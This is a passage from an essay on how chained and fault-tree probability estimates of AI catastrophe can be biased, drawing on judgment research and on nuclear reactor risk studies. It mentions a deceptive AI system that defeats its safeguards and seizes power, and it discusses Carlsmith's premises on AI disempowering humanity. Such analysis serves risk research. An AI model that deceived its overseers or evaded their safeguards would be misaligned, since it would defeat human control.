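In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This suggests that a fault tree or list of paths that omits routes to catastrophe will give too low a total, even if it has a catch-all branch like those in Barrett and Baum's tree. If the missing routes deserved 10 percentage points, an analyst who behaved like the participants would add only about 2 to 4 points for them. Several catch-alls can make the total too high, as they did in Kaufman's first cryonics estimate.

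Stage multiplication gives too low a probability if the analyst forgets one of the ways to complete a step, and too high a probability if they forget a necessary step.

### Describing the same event in more detail

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains results like these by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A more detailed description usually gets a higher probability. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", though both phrases cover the same deaths.

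Perhaps people take the mention of heart disease as a hint that it is common. To test this explanation, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Because the digit was random, it couldn't be a hint. Each couple has only one number of children, so the average estimates for the ten digits should add up to no more than 100 percent, but they added up to more.

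The theory also predicts that describing the alternatives in more detail makes an event seem less likely. Both sides of the AI debate could benefit from this effect. Soares lists about fifteen things that have to go right, and each one reminds readers of a way to fail. Adelstein lists five things that could prevent catastrophe, which may make survival seem more likely than a single question about it would.

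Support theory predicts that in path counting, a longer list of routes will produce a higher total even if the list contains nothing new. This can correct an estimate that was too low because the analyst had forgotten some routes, but it can also make the total too high, as it did with the couples. An OR gate in a fault tree has the same problem. In stage multiplication, splitting a step into several ways it could happen should raise the step's judged probability. Support theory doesn't cover splitting a step into several things that must all happen.

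Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. An analyst might therefore get more consistent answers by asking how many of 1,000 possible futures include the event.

Splitting an event into parts doesn't always raise the total probability people assign to it. Under support theory, the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100 percent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* in which these judgements sometimes added up to more than 100 percent and sometimes to less. A forecaster could give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and, when asked separately, give survival only 80 percent.

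### When a longer story seems more likely

Adding a requirement to an event can't make it more probable, but people sometimes judge that it does, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda in a way that suggested she was a feminist rather than a bank teller. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 percent chose the second option.

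Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had another 119 people rate each statement's probability on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82 percent still rated the longer one higher. Training helped somewhat, but 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

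A 1982 test on 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, is closer to the AI case. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension and invasion together.

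The longer story probably seemed more likely because the invasion supplied a cause for the suspension. Similarly, a story in which competition pushes a company to release a deceptive AI system, which then seizes power, might seem more probable than "AI seizes power". Adding stages raises the estimate here, which is the opposite of the error Yudkowsky worries about. But the experiment can't show which group was further from the truth. The analysts who saw only the suspension may have estimated too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion.

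People are less likely to judge a combined event more common than one of its parts when they first estimate the parts separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 percent of the students gave a higher second figure. When another group first estimated the percentage of men over 55, only 31 percent made this error. When the question kept that step and also asked about 100 men instead of percentages, the error rate fell to 11 percent.

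Multiplying the stage probabilities goes further, because the product can't be higher than any of them. But Tversky and Kahneman note that a strong causal link can also bias people's conditional probabilities. An analyst who has just imagined a deceptive AI system may too readily believe that it would then defeat its safeguards, which would make the product too high.

### Chains with known probabilities

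Errors are easier to identify in games of chance because the experimenter can calculate the correct probability. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambling on one event and gambling on a series of events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their implied estimates were too close to the probability of a single event.

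Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, tested this with spinners, which were discs with a rotating arrow and a black sector. Volunteers recruited through a student newspaper saw 12 sets of three spinners and estimated the chance that all three arrows in a set would stop in the black. When each black sector covered a quarter of its disc, the true chance was 1.6 percent, but the volunteers' average estimate was 13 percent, close to the 11 and 15 percent that Fischhoff cites from two earlier studies. When each sector covered an eighth, the true chance was 0.2 percent, and they estimated 8 percent.

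Difficulty writing down small numbers doesn't fully explain the problem. When Fischhoff asked another group to colour in three spinners so that a player would have a 25 percent chance of winning, they coloured about 40 percent of each spinner black, which gives a chance of only about 6 percent.

He also described the spinners as a chain that resembles an AI scenario. A landfill leaks dangerous chemicals, a person is exposed to them, and the exposure makes the person ill. People overestimated this chain's probability about as much as the abstract one's, and it made no clear difference whether they imagined themselves or someone else as the victim.

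People's direct answers are higher than the product even for spinners, where the product is correct. This weakens an argument that someone who agrees with Yudkowsky might make for the multiple-stage charge. Bates's respondents and Kokotajlo gave higher figures for the overall risk than their answers for the steps imply, which could suggest that multiplying had pushed the total down.

The same pattern appears when people supply the probabilities themselves. Tversky and Kahneman report that, in earlier studies, people generally gave two events together a higher probability than the product of their own estimates for the first event and for the second given the first. A mismatch between the direct answer and the product therefore can't show by itself which is better.

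The spinner experiments don't refute Yudkowsky's concern that analysts miss links between steps, because the spinners were independent and their probabilities were easy to see.

A reader who sees Carlsmith's six probabilities, most of them above 50 percent, but not their 5 percent product will probably overestimate the overall probability. Fischhoff advises against explaining an unlikely event to the public only as a chain of likelier ones, and recommends finding a way to present the low probability itself.

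### Do people avoid extreme probabilities?

Yudkowsky's third complaint was that people are reluctant to give a step a probability of 95 or 99 percent. Slovic and colleagues found the opposite when they asked 66 people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on being right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99 percent of the time but were right only 73 percent. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time.

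Such overconfidence can make a chain look far too likely. If an analyst gives each of six steps 99 percent, the product is 94 percent. If each step deserves 73 percent, the product is only 15 percent. Overconfidence that a step won't happen makes the product too low instead. Quiz questions about causes of death also differ from forecasts in public reports, where people may avoid extreme probabilities so they don't look rash. This evidence shows that not everyone is reluctant to use extreme probabilities, but Carlsmith and his reviewers may still have been.

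### The chance that at least one thing happens

Each person in Fischhoff's spinner groups also judged 12 single spinners. Those estimates imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one of the 12 arrows would stop in the black, but when asked directly, people put the chance at 67 percent. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events alone, although it can't be less likely than either. Their answers look as if they had averaged the two probabilities instead of combining them.

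This suggests that people who hear that any of several routes could lead to an AI catastrophe will tend to guess too low a total probability if they don't calculate it. The reverse multiple-stage fallacy is the opposite charge, that long lists of routes make totals too high. The formula for the probability of at least one route occurring removes the arithmetic error, but the result still depends on the probability given to each route, and people tend to overrate rare dangers.

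Slovic and colleagues report that students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. The ten rarest causes, which included botulism, tornadoes and venomous bites, together killed about 200 people a year, but the estimates for them added up to about 1,800. People greatly underestimated deaths from common causes such as stroke and overestimated dramatic deaths that newspapers report.

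A person who guesses the total probability of an event that can happen by many routes will probably guess too low. Someone who gives many far-fetched routes separate probabilities and combines them correctly may get a total that is too high. Overestimating is the more likely error at a fault tree's OR gates, where software usually combines the probabilities.

### Does splitting make answers more accurate?

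Consistent answers can still be wrong. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested accuracy by asking 280 people to estimate ten quantities that could be looked up. They randomly assigned each person either to guess a quantity outright or to estimate components that multiply to give it. The table shows seven of the ten quantities, with the factor by which a typical answer differed from the true figure. A factor of 2 means the answer was twice or half the true figure.

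| Quantity | Guessed outright | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, though only the improvements for accidents, wheat and area were clearly too large to be due to chance. It made estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier studies and found large gains for nine problems with huge, uncertain answers but no overall gain for the other six.

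MacGregor and Armstrong think people lack a feel for very large numbers, and give an example from their own field. An article Armstrong co-wrote printed 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the figure without questioning it. Splitting helps because people can estimate smaller, more familiar numbers and multiply them to get the large one. They expected the same to be true of tiny probabilities, such as the chance of dying of botulism, but their experiment didn't include any.

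If they are right, multiplying the probabilities of the stages should help most when the true risk is around one in a million. It would help less when the risk is around 5 or 50 percent, where people's direct guesses are less likely to be wrong by a factor of 90.

Splitting also helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. In the Argentine immigrants example they were not, as people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Whether developers have strong incentives to build advanced AI, one of Carlsmith's premises, is easier to judge than the overall risk. Whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment may not be, and the superforecasters were sharply divided over his last premise.

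Finally, errors in the parts shouldn't all run in the same direction. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. With six such parts, the product is about three times what it should be, and if all six are 20 percent too low, it is only about a quarter of what it should be. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to such correlated errors. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave high answers to one premise tended to give high answers to others, so AI estimates may well have this problem.

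### From known answers to AI forecasts

The form of a question can change the answer enormously, even when the event isn't split into parts. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions were. The researchers converted every answer to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

| What people estimated | Heart attacks | Car accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people affected | 13,011 | 6,195 |
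| Deaths, given the total number affected | 3,666 | 3,272 |
| Survivors for each death | 131 | 31 |
| Survivors, given the number of deaths | 27,477 | 6,813 |
| **True figure** | 16,250 | 2,500 |

For both conditions, the highest answer is more than 200 times the lowest. People who estimated survivors for each death may not have realised that a modest number implies few survivors overall, or that a low death rate requires a very large number. Asking for the chance of survival instead of the chance of catastrophe is a simpler change, but this result is a reason to ask for both in several forms and check whether the answers agree.

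AI forecasts also vary with wording. Superforecasters thought "advanced AI" was much more likely than AGI, but that gap may come from the definitions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of format. Bates's figures don't isolate it either, because he asked the same people both kinds of question, and they could have made their answers agree.

Some laboratory errors should matter less in published AI estimates than they did in experiments with spinners, because a professional has time to multiply properly and can check that a chain isn't likelier than its least likely step. Expertise alone gives less protection. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms that a patient might have by probability. On average, 91 percent of their answers ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

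Missing branches are harder to correct, because no calculation reveals what an analyst left out. The mechanics had years of experience with cars that wouldn't start, and still gave the missing causes less than half the weight they deserved. People who draw fault trees of an AI catastrophe have never seen such a catastrophe, so they are less likely to notice a missing branch.

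## What reactor safety studies got right and wrong

Nuclear power offers a rough check on chained estimates, because engineers have published such estimates for reactor accidents since the 1970s and several serious accidents have happened in that time.

The best-known estimate is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system, and say it helped inspire their work on AI.

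Before the Reactor Safety Study, regulators had little more than a poll of experts for estimating the probability of a severe accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

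In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a proper calculation of the risk of reactor accidents. It took about 60 people three years. Some AEC officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the project in 1975. The team knew that earlier calculations of this kind had usually given failure rates lower than common experience suggested.

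### How Rasmussen's team built the estimate

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, which is called a core melt. Rasmussen's team concluded that only a core melt could release large amounts of radioactivity, so they focused their estimate on core melts.

Reactor safety studies used an event tree for each kind of event that could disrupt cooling, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. The tree branched on whether each safety system worked. Fault trees gave the probability that a system would fail, based on the failure rates of pumps and valves and the error rates of the people who ran and maintained them.

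US reactors of the types the team studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, too few to estimate most component failure rates. The team borrowed figures from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants, and raised them for parts that would face extreme heat, steam or radiation. For most components, the top of the plausible range was 10 or 100 times the bottom. The team used a computer to repeatedly draw values from these ranges and combine them to estimate how uncertain the results were.

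The study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. It said this could be off by a factor of five in either direction, giving a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors expected to be running in the United States by about 1980, the central estimate meant one core melt every 200 years.

### One accident, step by step

One of the leading accident sequences for a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, begins when the plant loses grid power. The table shows the steps from there to a large release of radioactivity.

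| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.2 per year | 200,000 |
| The backup water supply that removes heat also fails | 0.00015 | 30 |
| Nobody restores grid power within about an hour, so the core melts | 0.2 | 6 |
| Power returns too late to run the systems that trap radioactivity | 0.5 | 3 |
| Pressure bursts the containment building | 0.6 | 1.8 |

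The team correctly conditioned the second probability on the loss of grid power. With grid power available, the backup water supply had only a 0.00004 probability of failing. Without grid power, some of the pumps depended on diesel generators, one of which was shared by the plant's two reactors. An analyst who used 0.00004 would have estimated the frequency of this kind of core melt at 1.6 per million reactor-years instead of 6.

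The team found another link between failures in a pair of valves that separated the high-pressure cooling system from a low-pressure emergency one. If both valves failed, the pressure would burst the emergency system outside the containment building. That single break would drain the reactor, disable its emergency cooling and let radioactivity escape. Staff could not tell if the first valve had already failed. The team put the risk at 4 per million reactor-years and calculated that monthly tests would cut it by a factor of about 20.

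The team did not know in detail how an earthquake would cause safety systems to fail together. In one calculation, a strong earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system. The chance of disabling two was one in a million if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000 if they always happened together. The team chose a figure between the two, 3 in 100,000, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 either way.

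### The Lewis review

The study drew so much criticism that in 1977 the Commission appointed seven outside reviewers, including both critics and defenders of the study, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chairman. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and the study a great advance on earlier ones. They were certain that its error range was too narrow, but couldn't say how wide it should have been. They also couldn't tell whether its estimate of the core-melt rate was too high or too low.

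They thought the rate might be too low because the team had probably missed some accident sequences and had handled common-cause failures poorly. It could also be too high, because many of the inputs reflected regulators' habit of assuming the worst and nobody could calculate how often resourceful operators would save a damaged plant.

Critics objected most strongly to a method for estimating linked failures. Operators insert control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction, and each rod fails to insert in about one of every 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, a particular group of three will all fail once in a trillion attempts. The study team also considered a model in which 1 percent of single failures involved every rod, which gave one in a million. They multiplied the two estimates and took the square root, getting one in a billion.

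Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of multiplying the two answers and taking the square root "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two is about one in two million, 500 times higher. The square root is so low because an absurdly small number pulls down a believable one, as happened with Bates's geometric mean of AI forecasts. By then, staff testing a reactor in Germany had found its whole rapid-shutdown system out of action. Counting that as one failure in 659 reactor-years, the reviewers estimated that such systems would fail four or five times as often as the 1975 study had predicted.

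The reviewers also objected to how the team had presented its results. The team had analyzed only two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, but had applied the results to 100 reactors. The executive summary told the public that a reactor accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite doing so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the review adds that the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded sound criticism. The Commission accepted the reviewers' findings, according to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*.

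Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, written for the power industry, argued that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. It agreed with Lewis and colleagues that the study's error range was too small, and estimated that it was too small by a factor of 13.

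### Browns Ferry and the shared cables

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and final versions of the study, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The plant had several backup systems, but builders had broken the rules for keeping the systems' cables apart, so the fire disabled many of the backups together.

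After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that could lower the pressure in the reactor. The only water still reaching it came from a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time, and the core did not melt.

Rasmussen's team had judged large fires to be a minor risk, partly because the rules required cables to be kept separate. After the Browns Ferry fire, they estimated that fires would cause one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, adding about 20 percent to the risk from all other causes. They concluded that their original judgement still seemed reasonable.

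Lewis and colleagues found a basic mistake in the new calculation. The last four valves had failed after five and a half hours, so the team assumed that they could have failed at random at any time, after five and a half hours on average. This gave a 63 percent chance that they would have failed before then, when the reactor needed more cooling. In fact, the valves ran on compressed air and stopped because they had used it up. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just travelled 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of travelling 500 on the next.

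The fire supports both sides of the argument over whether the total was too low or too high. It involved a common-cause failure that the team had underrated, but operators saved the reactor by improvising, which the main calculation had given them little credit for.

### Three Mile Island and the operators

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

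The emergency cooling started automatically. But a gauge seemed to show that the system had too much water, so the operators cut the emergency flow back, and about half the core melted.

The 1975 study had found that small leaks were the largest source of risk in pressurised-water reactors, so there was plenty of warning about the general kind of accident that later occurred.

| Size of the hole | Core melts per million reactor-years |
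|---|---|
| Half an inch to 2 inches | 20 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 6 |
| Over 6 inches | 3 |

The team had also found that human error often contributed more to a system's failure than broken equipment did. For example, after a leak, operators had to rearrange the emergency cooling system by hand once its first water supply ran out, and the chance that it would fail then depended largely on whether they did so correctly. In September 1978, six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's research and rules still gave too little attention to small leaks and human error.

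The study was much less successful at estimating what operators might do. It put the rate of small leaks at one per 1,000 reactor-years, and its two main accident sequences for these leaks imply that emergency cooling would fail in about 1.5 percent of them. If operators misread the situation and turned the cooling down in a tenth of these leaks, that error alone would cause 100 core melts per million reactor-years, twice the study's total for all causes.

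Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that were hard to analyse. A fault tree can easily include someone forgetting to open a valve, but it is harder to include trained people doing the wrong thing for a good reason, because the analyst has to imagine what they will see and believe. Analysts of AI accidents face the same problem when staff must decide whether a warning from their monitoring system is real.

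### Fukushima and the flood

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down, and diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, whose owner had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water flooded almost all the generators, along with electrical equipment and batteries. Three cores melted over the next few days.

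Rasmussen's team called the risk from tidal waves and hurricane waves in the United States "negligible" because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. That argument works only if designers expect large enough waves. For river floods, designers left a wide margin. At one site on the Mississippi, they planned for almost eight times the highest flow on record, based on the heaviest snow in a century combined with the fastest thaw and the largest imaginable rainstorm.

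The power-cut sequence described earlier shows how much one shared cause can raise the risk. Its figures are for a different type of reactor, but Fukushima's reactors also lost grid power and then most of their backups. The study multiplied 0.2 by 0.00015 by 0.2 because most power cuts are ordinary grid faults, which leave the generators undamaged and usually end within an hour. After a tsunami that floods the plant and wrecks the grid, all three events are close to certain. One such flood every 1,000 years would cause about 1,000 core melts per million reactor-years, compared with 6 from ordinary power cuts.

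Adding more generators in the same basement would hardly change the first number. One generator at Fukushima survived because it was on higher ground and was cooled by air instead of seawater. Operators used it to save two other reactors that had already been shut down for maintenance.

### Learning from near misses

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem after about 20 minutes. Engineers call an event like this a precursor because it contains some of the steps of a serious accident.

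A study the Commission published in 1982 used precursors to estimate the risk. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, researchers screened 19,400 reports that plants had filed between 1969 and 1979 and examined 529 in detail. They identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. For each one, they estimated the probability that the core would have suffered severe damage, given what had already gone wrong. Three Mile Island ranked first, at 100 percent, and the Browns Ferry fire second.

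Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gave between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That was 34 to 90 times the core-melt rate in the 1975 study. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities had set up after Three Mile Island, replied that the estimate was much too high because the researchers had given too little credit to other equipment and to operators' ability to recover.

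Precursors have a great advantage over a fault tree drawn from scratch because they include problems such as shared cables and misleading gauges whether or not an analyst thought of them. But researchers still have to estimate how likely the steps that didn't happen were, and the institute disputed those estimates. A single completed accident can also dominate the result. If the other 51 significant events had each had a 1 percent chance of damaging the core, Three Mile Island would have accounted for two-thirds of the total.

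### Predicted and observed core melts

Reactors have now run long enough for us to compare the 1975 rate with the record. The study covered only US light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and keep the nuclear reaction going. Applying its rate to other countries, and to the different design used at Chernobyl, goes beyond what the team claimed. The reactor-years in the table are rounded.

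| Reactors counted | Reactor-years | Melts predicted at 1 in 20,000 | Melts predicted at 1 in 4,000 | Accidents | Cores melted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| All light-water | 16,000 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| All power reactors | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In every row the central prediction is too low, by a factor of 2.5 to 5, and the pessimistic end of the team's range fits the record better. But the central rate still gave a 22 percent chance of at least one melt in US reactors. Any rate between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year is compatible with one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, so the US record can't confirm the estimate or rule it out.

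How strongly the record of light-water reactors worldwide counts against the predicted rate depends on whether we count accidents or melted cores. Two accidents melted four cores. At the central rate, the chance of two or more accidents was about 19 percent, while the chance of four or more independent accidents was only 0.9 percent. But three of the cores melted because of the same tsunami, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence against the predicted rate. Counting them as one accident hides the fact that a rate calculated for one reactor at a time doesn't show that one event could melt three.

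The estimated rate also depends on when the count stops. The Lewis review gave its figure of 659 reactor-years shortly before Three Mile Island. One melt in that time would imply a rate 30 times the prediction, compared with four times if the count for US reactors runs to today. Stopping just after an accident makes the rate look high, but the later record includes reactors that owners improved because of the accident, so it may make the reactors of 1975 look safer than they were.

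In a similar calculation in 2012, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,500 reactor-years. That is one in 3,625 reactor-years, which they rounded to one in 5,000. The objection about counting cores applies to their result, since counting accidents instead would have given one in 7,250. They also used a Soviet reactor of the 1980s as a guide to the risk at every other plant.

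In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette analysed the cost of more than 170 nuclear accidents and incidents. They found that costly events had become rarer per reactor, especially after Chernobyl, but that the worst ones were still extremely expensive. Including smaller events gives a firmer estimate of how often something goes wrong. It helps less with the worst accidents, because Fukushima alone accounted for more than half of the damage in their data.

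A broader definition of a core melt would make the prediction look worse. Some fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and including these accidents would raise the worldwide count from three to six. But the three added accidents happened in reactor designs that the 1975 study didn't cover, and each damaged only a small part of the core.

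### Where the studies were too pessimistic

Rasmussen's team expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant. They estimated that a melt would most likely cause less than one death, and that only one in 170 would kill more than ten people within a year. Three Mile Island fitted this well. The containment building held, very little radioactive iodine escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on local people's health.

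Some of the team's assumptions about releases were too cautious. They used experiments with small samples to estimate the share of radioactive material that escapes from melting fuel. A small sample has more surface area relative to its volume than a reactor core, so it probably releases a larger share. The team realised this but made no allowance for it, because nobody had done a large experiment. They also moved 10 percent of the probability of each size of release into the next larger size and 10 percent into the next smaller one. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" and noted that it raised the estimated risk.

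In 2012 the Commission finished a new analysis of Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants in the original study. It found that radioactive releases would generally be smaller and slower than earlier studies had assumed, giving people more time to evacuate. It also found that the risk of anyone dying from radiation soon after an accident was close to zero.

Fukushima also caused far fewer radiation injuries than many people had feared. The United Nations committee that studies radiation has found no documented harm to residents' health from the radiation. But Japanese officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths, many among elderly people, to the evacuation and its after-effects. The 1975 study calculated seven kinds of harm, including cancers and contaminated land, but not deaths from evacuation.

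It also underestimated the maximum cost. The worst accident it considered would cause $14 billion of damage outside the plant, or about $60 billion in 2016 prices. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and cleanup outside the Fukushima plant at well over $100 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because that figure covers damage from three reactors, but the study had given its worst case a probability of only one in a billion per reactor-year.

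We can't rely on cautious assumptions about radiation to cancel out missing causes of accidents, because the two affect different parts of the calculation and nobody knows their relative sizes in advance. The same is true of AI risk models. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals can get past an AI system's safeguards, which raises their estimates but doesn't correct for any kind of attack they left out.

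### How well the studies ranked the weak points

Lewis and colleagues trusted the study's comparisons between accidents more than its estimate of total risk. They recommended using the study to decide what to research and inspect, but advised against relying on absolute probabilities where data were poor.

The record mostly supports the reactor safety studies. They ranked small leaks above large ones as a cause of core melts, and Three Mile Island was in effect a small leak. For boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima, they listed failure to remove heat after a shutdown among the leading causes. Identifying the faulty valve arrangement was useful even if the figure of 4 per million was wrong. By 1978 the problem had already been dealt with at the affected reactors.

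Comparisons between accident sequences are more reliable than estimates of total risk, partly because some errors affect every sequence equally. If the true rate of power cuts is twice the estimate, every sequence that starts with a power cut becomes twice as likely and their order stays the same. Errors in the later steps can change the order. Suppose one accident needs two failures and has an estimated rate of 10 per million, and another needs four and has a rate of 6 per million. If every failure is twice as likely as estimated, the rates become 40 and 96 per million, and the second accident is now the more likely one.

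The ranking was much worse for hazards that the team had dismissed after a brief analysis. The team estimated that earthquakes would cause about one core melt per 10 million reactor-years, and thought the true rate was no higher than one per million. NUREG-1150, the Commission's 1990 study of five plants, estimated at least 3 per million from earthquakes at Peach Bottom and about 20 per million from fires. The fire estimate was several times the estimate for all failures that start inside the plant's own systems. These are estimates too, but they show that hazards near the bottom of the 1975 list may have belonged near the top.

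The 1990 study also describes new ways to rescue a damaged reactor and failures that engineers had recognised less well in 1975, such as leaking seals on the main cooling pumps and links between systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised readers to view core-damage rates below 1 in 100,000 with caution, partly because the analysis might have left out some events. Like the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues discuss, omissions matter most when the calculated risk is very small.

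Critics have continued to find optimistic assumptions in newer studies. In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the studies assumed plants always obeyed safety rules, although regulators recorded more than a thousand violations a year. The studies also assumed the steel vessel around the core could not break, although concern about brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. Many violations don't affect the risk of a core melt, and the weakness at Yankee Rowe was found before it caused a break. But the cables at Browns Ferry show how breaking one rule can let a single failure disable several safeguards.

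The 1975 team could draw on decades of experience with pumps and valves, and nobody estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has anything comparable. Even so, Lewis and colleagues thought a range of a factor of five either way, or 25-fold from bottom to top, was too narrow for a reactor. Carlsmith's low and high overall estimates for AI catastrophe, 1 and 40 percent, are only 40-fold apart.

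## How to find the step that matters most

The reviewers of the 1975 reactor study trusted its ranking of accidents more than its overall figure. Ranking the steps of a chained scenario is harder. In a pure chain, where every step must happen and there is no other route, changing each step's probability by the same proportion can't show which step matters most, because halving any one of them halves the total. Carlsmith's 5.1 percent estimate falls to 2.6 percent whether the analyst halves the probability that advanced systems become feasible or the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

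Changing each figure by one percentage point doesn't help much either, because it always ranks the least likely step first, and readers can already find that step in the original list. An extra point on a 40 percent step raises the total by one part in 40, compared with one part in 95 for a 95 percent step.

### How far each step could move

The steps differ in how far their probabilities can rise. The table shows what Carlsmith's overall probability would be if he became certain of one premise and left the others unchanged.

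| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if this premise were certain | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 7.9% | 1.54 |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 1.25 |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 12.8% | 2.5 |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 1.54 |
| Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% | 2.5 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 1.05 |

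Carlsmith gave the last premise 95 percent, so raising it could hardly increase his total, but replacing it with the superforecasters' 40 percent would cut the total by more than half, to 2.2 percent. Readers who suspect that an estimate is too low should therefore start with the low-probability steps. If they suspect it is too high, they should also check the steps that the analyst treated as nearly certain, because analysts may not have examined them closely, as Carlsmith admitted about his 95 percent.

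### Importance measures

Engineers rank the events in a fault tree with importance measures. These compare the current risk, R, with the risk if an event were certain, R₁, and the risk if it were impossible, R₀. Three are in common use:

- Birnbaum importance, R₁ − R₀, is the difference between the risk with the event and the risk without it.
- Fussell-Vesely importance, (R − R₀) / R, is the share of the current risk that would disappear if the event could never happen.
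- Risk achievement worth, R₁ / R, is the number of times the risk would multiply if the event were certain.

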